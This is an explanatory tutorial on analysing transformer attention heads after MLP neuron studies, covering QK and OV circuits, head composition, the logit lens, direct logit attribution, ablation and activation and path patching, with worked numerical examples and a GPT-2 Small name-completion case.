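# Analysing attention sublayers in transformers after neuron-level studies of the MLPs

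## What an attention sublayer computes and what neuron studies leave open

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses a version of it. These models predict the next token from the tokens so far. They consist of a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which many papers call a feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

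Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to reconstruct the computation behind a model's predictions from its weights and internal activations. One approach is to study MLP neurons, the individual hidden units of an MLP sublayer. This can show which texts activate a neuron and which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. Researchers analyse attention to learn what neuron studies leave open, which is how the information a neuron responds to reached the position in the text where the neuron activates.

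### What a neuron study delivers

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these lists and found at least one for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. For instance, a neuron in layer 13 responded to sentence beginnings that stop partway through a time range, such as one ending "between 3 pm and 7".

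A neuron also has a fixed output vector, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation. The unembedding matrix turns the model's final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by this matrix ranks the tokens by how strongly the neuron promotes them. One neuron in layer 15 most strongly promoted "each", and 68% of the 50 beginnings that activated it most did continue with "each", including a sentence about bees and wasps that resemble each other. Such close matches were uncommon. Even in the upper layers, a neuron's top promoted token matched the actual continuation of its strongest example in only about 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In layers 1 to 10, the agreement was close to zero.

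Neurons in recent models are usually gated, meaning that each has two input vectors and its activation is the product of their responses to the input. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, studied such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They split each neuron's weights into separate directions, each tied to a small group of vocabulary tokens, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. They found these directions without running the model on any text, and the resulting descriptions won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as descriptions based on activating texts.

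None of this explains why the time-range neuron activates at the position of "7", a token that on its own has nothing to do with opening hours. The words that make it part of a time range are at earlier positions, and an MLP applies the same function at every position, taking only that position's vector as input. Attention must already have added information about "between 3 pm and" to the vector at "7", because no other part of a transformer can move information between positions. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by tracking, for each position, the set of input positions whose information is available there. Each set starts with only the position itself, and only attention can enlarge it.

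### The residual stream

The model keeps one vector for each token position and updates it as the layers go by. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every sublayer adds its output to it. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ when it enters a layer. The layer computes

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

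The attention term depends on every vector up to position $i$, the MLP term on one vector only.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A sublayer reads by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix and writes by adding its result back. What it writes stays there unless a later sublayer cancels it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their outputs. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up room in the stream by writing the negative of what they read.

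Modern models normalise the stream before each sublayer. Most of that operation is a fixed linear map that one can merge into the neighbouring weights, but it also divides each vector by its spread, which differs from position to position. The sums below are therefore exact only if one holds that spread at its value in the run under study, which is the usual practice.

### One head, step by step

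An attention sublayer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Take one head and one position $i$, the position that is to receive information. The head first multiplies the stream vectors by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

The query $q_i$ at position $i$ is compared with the key $k_j$ at position $j$, and the better they match, the more of the value $v_j$ is passed to position $i$. All three vectors have far fewer dimensions than the stream vector. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 and each of the eight heads in a sublayer had 64.

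The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension $d_h$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ for } j > i.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the entries of $q_i$ and $k_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so with 64 dimensions a typical score without the division would have a magnitude of around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would make the gradients of the softmax that follows too small to learn from. The $-\infty$ is the causal mask, which gives later positions a weight of exactly zero so that a prediction cannot depend on the tokens it is meant to predict.

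Softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The full grid of these weights, with a row for every query position, is the head's attention pattern. Position $i$ "attends" to position $j$ when $a_{ij}$ is large. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the stream:

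$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = r_i W_O.$$

For example, suppose the text so far is "Dogs almost always", and at the third position the head's scores are 4 for "Dogs", 1 for "almost" and 0 for "always". The exponentials of these scores are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. "Dogs" gets about 20 times the weight of "almost" because $e^{4-1} \approx 20$. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them.

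Let the head have two dimensions and the stream three. Suppose the value at "Dogs" is $(2, 0)$, with the first entry marking a plural noun, and the values at "almost" and "always" are both $(0, 1)$. The weighted average is

$$r_3 = 0.936\,(2,0) + 0.047\,(0,1) + 0.017\,(0,1) \approx (1.872,\ 0.064).$$

With the output matrix below, the head writes

$$h_3 = (1.872,\ 0.064)\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx (0.936,\ 0.064,\ -1.872)$$

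to the stream at "always". That vector now carries a trace of the plural "Dogs", two positions back, which any later sublayer can pick up.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Queries and keys meet in a dot product, so the score depends on the single matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Values pass straight on to the output matrix, so what the head writes depends on $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$:

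$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, which reverses the order of the products. The query and key weights make up the QK circuit, which determines the positions a head attends to. The value and output weights make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and in what form. Each circuit's matrix is as wide as the stream, but its rank is at most $d_h$, so a head can use only a small part of what the stream contains.

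The separation lets researchers trace contributions through a head by multiplication, because the rest of the head is a linear function of its input once they record its attention pattern on some text and hold it fixed. The separation also limits what a head can compute, and Elhage and colleagues found traces of this limit in models with a single attention layer. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" will also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This happens because neither circuit involves all three words at once: the QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay".

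*Legible-by-Construction*, a 2026 paper on redesigned attention, treats the attention pattern as "already legible", because anyone can plot it, and the OV circuit as opaque. That seems right about the OV circuit, but it seems to overstate how legible the pattern is. A plot shows where a head attends but not why. It can also mislead readers about how much information the head moves. The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, often on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position before plotting, which makes those tokens faint in the plot.

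### Adding up the heads

Vaswani and colleagues described the last step of the sublayer differently. In their version the model joins the results of all heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into horizontal blocks, one for each head, gives an identity:

$$\big[\, r_i^1 \;\; r_i^2 \;\cdots\; r_i^H \,\big] \begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i^h W_O^h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h_i^h .$$

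The attention sublayer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs. Heads in the same layer don't depend on one another, so a researcher can examine them one at a time. The final logits are likewise a sum of direct contributions from every head, every MLP and the original embedding. These sums don't capture indirect effects, though. Two heads may write vectors that partly cancel, and a later MLP may respond to the combined output of two heads in a way that neither would trigger alone.

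The sum also leads back to the neuron. Before its nonlinearity, an ordinary ungated neuron takes the dot product of the stream with an input vector $w$. Substituting the heads' outputs gives

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} \cdot w = x_i \cdot w + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h \,\big(x_j W_{OV}^h\big) \cdot w .$$

The first term is the position's own contribution, and each remaining term is the amount that one head brought from one position. In the "Dogs almost always" case, suppose the stream at "always" was $(0, 1, 0)$ before attention and the neuron's input vector is $(2, -1, 0)$. The position's own vector contributes $-1$. Through the head, "Dogs" contributes $1.872$, "almost" $-0.047$ and "always" $-0.017$. The total is about 0.81. If the nonlinearity sets negative inputs to zero, as in the original transformer, the neuron is inactive without the head and active with it. The only positive contribution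 came from "Dogs", two positions earlier. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron would learn that it responds to adverbs after a plural noun. With the formula, the researcher can also identify which head made that response possible and where the head got the information.

In a deep model this goes back only one step, since each $x_j$ already contains whatever earlier layers wrote there. It also takes the weights $a_{ij}$ as given. Recent work that follows neurons through a whole network has much the same limit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must be singular despite the plural noun in between. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. However,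 their method treats the attention weights as constants when scoring neurons, so a neuron gets credit for what it passes along through attention but none for changing where a head attends. The method therefore doesn't explain why the last position attends to "athlete" and not to "managers".

### Composition

Explaining where a head attends often means looking at earlier heads. A head in the second layer or above works on a stream to which other heads have already written, and it can make use of their output in its queries, its keys or its values. Split the stream at each position into $u$, the part that one earlier head wrote, and $e$, everything else. Apart from the scaling, the later head's score is then

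$$(e_i + u_i)\, W_{QK}\, (e_j + u_j)^{\top} = e_i W_{QK} e_j^{\top} + u_i W_{QK} e_j^{\top} + e_i W_{QK} u_j^{\top} + u_i W_{QK} u_j^{\top}.$$

The term with $u_i$ alone is query composition, or Q-composition, in which the earlier head changes the query at position $i$. The term with $u_j$ alone is key composition, or K-composition, in which the earlier head changes the key at position $j$. The last term combines both. These changes alter the attention pattern, so a head can attend based on context that the tokens at $i$ and $j$ do not themselves contain. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on key composition.

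*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of key composition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" in another phrase, with a weight of 0.87. A plot of the attention pattern would show this link but not its cause. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and had written Zambia-related features (directions in the activations that stand for a recognisable property) to the position of "a". The later head tends to link places that do not belong together, and the weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia".

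Value composition, or V-composition, changes what the later head moves but not its attention pattern. If one head carries information from position $m$ to position $j$, and a later head carries it from $j$ to $i$, the pair acts like a single head. Its pattern is the product of the two patterns, and its OV matrix is the product $W_{OV}^{1} W_{OV}^{2}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together act like a head that attends two tokens back. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so a large model has far more than anyone could inspect individually.

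The weights give a first estimate of how strongly two heads are connected. For value composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{1} W_{OV}^{2} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{2} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is high when the later head reads the directions that the earlier one writes. It is easy to get wrong in practice: a software bug led Elhage and colleagues to plot a different quantity in their original diagram, and the corrected version showed more composition than they had first reported. Even a correct ratio only shows that two heads could communicate. Whether they do so on a given text takes an intervention, such as removing or replacing one head's output.

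### Why a head is harder to describe than a neuron

On a text of 1,000 tokens, a neuron has 1,000 activations, one for each position, and a list of the highest ones with their surrounding text describes much of its behaviour. An attention head has 500,500 weights on the same text, one for each pair of positions that the causal mask allows. A researcher has to work out which tokens attended to which and, separately, what information moved between them.

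The outputs differ too. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u},$$

in which each neuron $u$ contributes its activation $n_u$ times one fixed vector. A neuron can write more or less of that vector and nothing else. A head with 64 dimensions can write any combination of 64 directions, and the combination changes with the text.

The choice of those dimensions is also arbitrary. If we multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse, the head computes exactly what it did before, even though the entries of its value vectors change. The worked example used a "plural" entry for convenience, but in a real head there is no reason for a single entry to mean anything. An MLP lacks this freedom because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers at least some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

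Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has units by representing features as overlapping combinations of units. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to the previous one. The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the researchers were fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct. They had not yet done the more direct test of building three simpler heads that together reproduce the original.

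For a neuron, polysemanticity implies superposition, because the neuron writes a single direction and later layers can tell its meanings apart only by using other neurons' outputs. A head can write unrelated things in different directions, so later layers can tell them apart using that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues had not determined whether their example involves superposition, and the field has not settled whether the single head is the right unit to study.

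### Changes in current models

Three common design changes modify these formulas without invalidating them. Older models added position information to the stream itself. Most current ones use rotary encodings, which act on the queries and keys instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The score then depends on the distance between two positions, so a head in effect has a different QK matrix for each distance. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head keeps its own queries and its own block of the output matrix, so the outputs still add up, but the weights of heads in a group are no longer independent. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, compresses each position into one short vector and computes every head's values and most of each key from it. A separate rotary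 part of the key encodes position. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a small model of this type, with 114 million parameters, and found that the short vector retained nearly all the information about whether a token named a character but little about the token's position. Larger models may divide this information differently.

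## How introductory studies order the work and what tools they use

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many tutorials use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The formulas for a single head apply to all 144, but they don't show which heads matter when the model completes a particular sentence. Courses and tutorials largely agree on the tools for finding those heads but differ more on where a newcomer should begin.

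### Attention first or neurons first

Elhage and colleagues began reverse-engineering transformers by removing the MLPs and studying models with no attention layers, then one, then two. Without attention, a model can only predict the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer lets the model use earlier tokens, and a second makes composition possible, so each model introduces one new mechanism. Elhage and colleagues said they left out the MLPs because attention heads posed problems that had not come up in earlier research on image models and were easier to study separately. They had also had much less success in understanding MLPs, which they called a major weakness of their work.

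Several courses keep roughly this order. ARENA, a London bootcamp for AI safety engineers, listed these topics for autumn 2026: building GPT-2, using TransformerLens (a software library for recording and changing a model's activations), induction heads, and indirect object identification (choosing the right name to complete a sentence), followed by steering and probing. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), a learner's log, describes introductory exercises in which learners look for induction heads, analyse QK and OV circuits, and compute composition scores between heads. Superposition is the last of the chapter's 12 exercise sets. A note in the project's code repository marks everything after the first two sets as optional, although Kaieda was unsure whether it was current.

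A spring 2026 course at UChicago taught attention first, MLPs and factual recall in the next lecture, and transformer circuits after that. *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026) covers circuits with zero, one and two layers before larger models. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), part of a class handbook from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, builds on a chapter about QK and OV circuits. The Transformer Circuits Thread has exercises in which learners write the weights of attention heads by hand.

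Other researchers start with neurons and add heads later. In a series of informal progress reports on GPT-2 XL, one researcher adapted a patching notebook to score individual MLP neurons instead of whole layers. A couple of hundred plots showed a narrow band of neurons running through many layers and a wide group within one layer. The researcher then added attention heads to the plots. The researcher wanted to collect links between neurons and contexts and then cluster the neurons, as others had done for image networks. Neurons suit that aim because each has a single activation at each position. Both patterns are tentative because the researcher was not yet confident that the code was correct.

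Work on image models also gives a reason to start with neurons. Bau Lab's *Week 0* introduces causal methods using a network that generates pictures of bedrooms, in which some neurons control whether lamps appear. Anyone can see whether a lamp has gone from the picture, but the effect of an attention head in a language model is rarely so easy to check.

A third group of courses is ordered by method or concept. Northeastern University (2026) scheduled the logit lens in week 1, activation patching in week 5 and circuits in week 8. Bau Lab's handbook, *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, puts representation before computation. Tsugrii's *First Principles of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers features and superposition before the techniques for tracing a prediction. Neel Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) lists activation patching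 and sparse autoencoders as essential and direct logit attribution as nice to have. Nanda's earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started*, puts more weight on a mechanical intuition for the whole transformer.

Courses that proceed component by component usually cover attention before MLPs, but this order isn't typical of introductory teaching as a whole. Teaching material that starts with neurons is much harder to find. One small tutorial, *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025), puts neither first. It trains a tiny transformer on a nonlinear problem, then removes each kind of sublayer to show that the model needs both. For someone who has already studied a model's neurons, the order probably matters less than having a prediction to trace, and the steps for tracing one are much the same from either starting point.

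### A prompt, a contrast and a number

The usual workflow begins with a behaviour small enough to measure. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that analyses GPT-2 Small from start to finish, uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The model should continue with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The notebook builds eight such prompts from four templates. Every name is a single token and every prompt has the same length, because otherwise the same position would hold different parts of the sentence in different prompts, and averages over prompts would be hard to interpret.

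The next step is to reduce the behaviour to one number, the logit difference:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

$\Delta$ averages 3.55 over the eight prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across individual prompts, a wide spread for such similar sentences.

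Taking the difference between the two names' logits removes whatever raises both equally, such as the evidence that a person should come next. The analysis therefore can't explain why the model predicts a name at all. Using each pair of names in both roles also removes any general preference for one of them. In GPT-2 Small, for example, a constant in the final normalisation step raises "John" over "Mary" by about one logit. *Your First Analysis*, a beginners' tutorial, contrasts a prompt containing "love" with one containing "hate", but attributes only the logit of "great". On that measure, a head that raised every adjective would look as important as one that responded to the sentiment.

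TransformerLens also recommends guessing the mechanism before measuring anything. A single head at the last position would have difficulty counting names, since a weight of 0.3 on each of two identical "John" vectors produces the same output as a weight of 0.6 on one. Some component probably has to detect the repetition earlier, at the second "John". Then either an MLP erases the repeated name from the residual stream, or a late head avoids the repeated name and copies the other. The first guess predicts that MLPs will account for most of the logit difference, and the second that attention heads will.

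### Finding the sublayers and heads that write the answer

The logit lens gives a first rough location. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream after an intermediate layer $l$, as if the model had no later layers:

$$\text{logits}^{(l)} = \text{Norm}\big(x^{(l)}\big)\, W_U.$$

Northeastern University's *Week 1* illustrates the lens with "Miles Davis plays the", where the top prediction changes from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", then "trumpet". In the name prompts, the lens shows almost no preference for the right name at the last position until layer 7 (TransformerLens counts layers from 0). Nearly all the rise in that preference comes from layer 9's attention sublayer, and the preference weakens after that.

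The lens assumes that intermediate layers already use the final layer's format. Early layers may not, so a meaningless reading there does not show that the information is missing. Even a meaningful reading is not causal evidence. In translations from French to Chinese, for example, the lens often shows English words in the middle layers. Northeastern University asks students whether the model really passes through English or the unembedding matrix simply favours English tokens. The lens also reads only one position at a time. In the name task, much of the relevant work before layer 7 happens at the second "John", so a plot for the last position misses it.

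Direct logit attribution splits the final answer by component instead of by depth. Let $y_k$ be what component $k$ writes at the last position, and let $u$ be the unembedding vector of the right token minus that of the wrong one. With $\sigma$ for the spread of the complete final stream, the component's share is

$$c_k = \frac{y_k \cdot u}{\sigma}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_k c_k.$$

This form assumes that the weights already include the fixed parts of layer normalisation and that any constant left over cancels, as it does across the notebook's paired prompts.

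The following numbers are invented. The stream has four dimensions, $u = (1, -1, 0, 0)$, and heads A and B belong to the same attention sublayer.

| Component | Vector written | Dot product with $u$ | Share of $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | $(3, -3, 0, 0)$ | 6 | 3 |
| Head B | $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ | −2 | −1 |
| MLP | $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Final stream | $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ | 4 | 2 |

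The final stream has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so each share is half the dot product. At the level of sublayers, attention contributes 2 and the MLP contributes nothing. Splitting attention into heads shows that the 2 is the net result of one head pushing towards the right answer and another pushing against it.

Because of layer normalisation, the table only approximates what would happen if a component were removed. Going by the table, removing head B would raise $\Delta$ from 2 to 3. But the removal also changes the stream to $(3, -3, 2, -2)$, with a spread of about 2.55, so $\Delta$ rises only to about 2.35, even if every other vector stays the same. Removing the MLP, whose share is zero, would shrink the spread to about 1.58 and raise $\Delta$ to about 2.53. In a real model, one component usually affects the overall spread much less than in this tiny example, and researchers generally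 accept the approximation.

In GPT-2 Small, attribution supported the guess about a late head. The TransformerLens analysis showed that only the attention sublayers mattered much, and only a few heads within them. Two heads in layer 9 pushed strongly towards the right name, while one head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 pushed strongly away from it, which few people would have predicted.

The main weakness of direct logit attribution is that it covers only the last step. A head that detects the repeated name and passes that information to a later head may write nothing along $u$. Its share would then be zero even if the model could not do the task without it.

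### Why attention patterns mislead

Once a study has identified a few heads, the natural next step is to plot where they attend. For heads that write the answer directly, only the last position's row of the attention pattern matters. In the notebook, the heads that contribute most for and against the right answer all attend to the name of the person who should receive the bag. This suggests that they all use that name, but some write it with the opposite sign.

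An attention plot labels each position with its input token, but the weights apply to the vectors at those positions, which may have little to do with the tokens. In the later layers, for example, a head may give a full stop a high weight because the residual stream there holds a summary of the sentence, not because the head responds to punctuation.

When there is no relevant information to retrieve, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which every later position can see. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models' predictions collapsed on long texts once the first few tokens had dropped out of the stored context. Keeping four of those tokens restored the predictions, and replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well. This suggests that the models needed early tokens to absorb attention,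 but that the content of those tokens mattered little. This is one reason to be careful about prompts that start abruptly. TransformerLens adds a start-of-text marker to its prompts, even though GPT-2's training did not use one in this way, because the model often behaves more steadily with it.

A large weight can also move very little. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "Mary" a weight of 0.1, and that their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5 (again invented numbers). The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "Mary" one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Weighting by value length, as Elhage and colleagues do, corrects this error but does not show whether a later component uses what the head moved. For a head that writes directly to the answer, a better quantity is

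$$\frac{a_{ij}\,\big(x_j W_{OV}\big)\cdot u}{\sigma},$$

which gives the amount that the head adds to the logit difference from each position. Here $x_j$ is the normalised vector that the head reads.

An older dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions at all underlies these practical problems. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019) that they generally do not. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, trained on tasks such as sentiment classification. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of how much each word mattered. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also shuffle the weights or construct very different ones while hardly changing the prediction. They reasoned that if two incompatible patterns of weights lead to the same prediction, there is little basis for treating either as the reason for it.

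In *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input and left the rest of the network unchanged, which does not show that any trained model would use those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This was sometimes possible, but the resulting weights were less useful than the originals when a simpler network had to rely on them. On some datasets, a model with uniform weights did about as well as one with learned weights, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

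Both sides seem partly right. Jain and Wallace showed that an attention pattern alone is weak evidence. One reason is that moving weight between two positions with similar value vectors barely changes the head's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make learned patterns arbitrary. The dispute concerned models with a single attention layer, whereas a transformer has many heads whose outputs feed into one another. Finding out what a particular pattern contributes in a transformer requires experiments, and the remaining tools in the workflow are ways of intervening on the model.

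### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's output and measures how much the result suffers:

$$E_k = \Delta_{\text{intact}} - \Delta_{\text{without } k}.$$

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of texts. The results can be very different. Suppose a head writes 10 units along some direction on average and 11 on the prompt under study. Zero ablation removes all 11 units, including the average 10, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation removes only the one unit specific to this prompt.

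Zero ablation can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting damage is then poor evidence of a component's role in the task. For example, removing the first MLP in GPT-2 Small ruins the model's performance in general, so an ablation study of almost any task would rank that MLP as vital. TransformerLens's tentative explanation is that later layers read this MLP's output in place of the token embedding.

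The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are averaged. If they are all sentences in which the model must choose a name, the average still carries the information that a name should come next, so ablation cannot identify which components supply that information. Averaging over unrelated texts removes it, but also removes much else.

Both kinds of ablation can also understate a component's role when other components compensate for its loss. GPT-2 Small, for example, has backup heads that contribute more when the usual ones are ablated. So even if ablating a head has little effect, the model may normally use it.

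### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a second prompt instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that leads to a different answer. They then run the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied from the clean run. A normalised score shows how much of the right answer comes back:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

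All three differences use the clean prompt's right and wrong answers. In the notebook, the clean average is 3.55 and the corrupted average is −3.55, so a patch that leaves the model undecided between the names, with $\Delta = 0$, scores 0.5. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means the patch lowered the difference below the corrupted average.

Patching the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time, shows where the deciding information is. In the name task, it is at the second mention of the giver until about layer 7, then moves to the last position during layers 7 and 8. Patching attention sublayers and then single heads narrows down which ones move it. In the TransformerLens analysis, this revealed heads in the early and middle layers that direct logit attribution had missed.

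Patching can also measure how much of a head's effect comes from a change in where it attends and how much from a change in what it reads there. The first test copies only the attention pattern from the clean run, and the second copies only the value vectors. In the name task, the effect of the early and late heads came from their patterns, and that of the middle heads came from their values. For each head, the two effects added up to roughly the effect of patching its whole output. Patching can therefore answer, for a specific head and task, the question researchers have debated about attention weights in general.

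The weakness of patching is that it detects only what differs between the prompts, so the results depend on which prompts are chosen. Here both prompts contain the same two names in the same order at the start, so the components that recognise them as names can score near zero even if they are essential. Some researchers instead corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings. They then don't have to design a matching sentence, but the noise can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the question. The guidance from TransformerLens is to try several contrasts and work out beforehand what each one could reveal.

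Testing every activation this way takes many runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, by treating the model as linear around one run. According to TransformerLens, the estimate works well for small changes, such as replacing the output of one head, but poorly for large ones, such as replacing a whole residual stream.

### Tracing what feeds a head

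Activation patching identifies which heads matter but not how they are connected. If an early head and a late head both matter, the early one may be changing the late one's query, or the two may be affecting the output through separate paths. Path patching tests one connection at a time. Wang and colleagues developed it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of name choosing that the notebook repeats in simplified form.

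Take an early head as the sender and the query of a later head as the receiver. After storing the activations from both prompts, the researcher runs the clean prompt with the sender's output from the corrupted run and holds all other heads at their clean outputs. This run serves only to record the query that the receiver now computes. If one also holds the MLPs in between fixed, and leaves aside normalisation, that query is

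$$q_i' = \big(x_i - h_i^{\text{clean}} + h_i^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\, W_Q,$$

where $h_i$ is the sender's output at position $i$. In a final run on the clean prompt, the researcher gives the receiver this altered query, lets everything after it proceed normally, and measures the fall in $\Delta$. A large fall means that the sender affects the answer through the receiver's query. The same procedure works for keys and values, so it can detect each of the three kinds of composition in action.

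Wang and colleagues let the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute their outputs, so their "direct" connections include effects that pass through MLPs. Studies that freeze the MLPs measure a narrower effect, and their results are not strictly comparable. Path patching still depends on the chosen contrast. It also scales badly, because GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 possible connections when queries, keys and values are counted separately. Researchers therefore start from the heads that write the answer and work backwards, and a mistake early in the search can make them miss a whole branch of the circuit.

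### Testing on other text

Eight sentences from four templates are enough to find candidate heads but not to establish what those heads do in general. TransformerLens checks some of them on a sequence of random tokens repeated once, measuring how much each head attends to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, or to the token after that copy. The last measurement identifies induction heads, which makes them a convenient first exercise. But the score depends only on the attention pattern, so it also picks out heads that attend in the same way and then suppress the token they attend to.

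Ordinary text is a harder test of a head's proposed description, because a head that copies names in the templates might copy many other kinds of words elsewhere. Researchers collect passages in which the head is active, check whether the description fits them, and ablate the head there to see which predictions get worse. Introductory material covers this test less than the earlier steps. Northeastern University set aside two weeks of its 2026 course for further experiments on scale or diversity, after students had formed their hypotheses.

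For the name task, at least, the quick workflow can be checked against a more thorough study by Wang and colleagues, which described a circuit of 26 heads in seven categories. The TransformerLens workflow, which explicitly traded some rigour for speed, recovered the circuit's early, middle and late stages and the heads that suppress the right answer, but missed several minor heads and the entire category of backup heads.

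## Induction heads and repeated sequences

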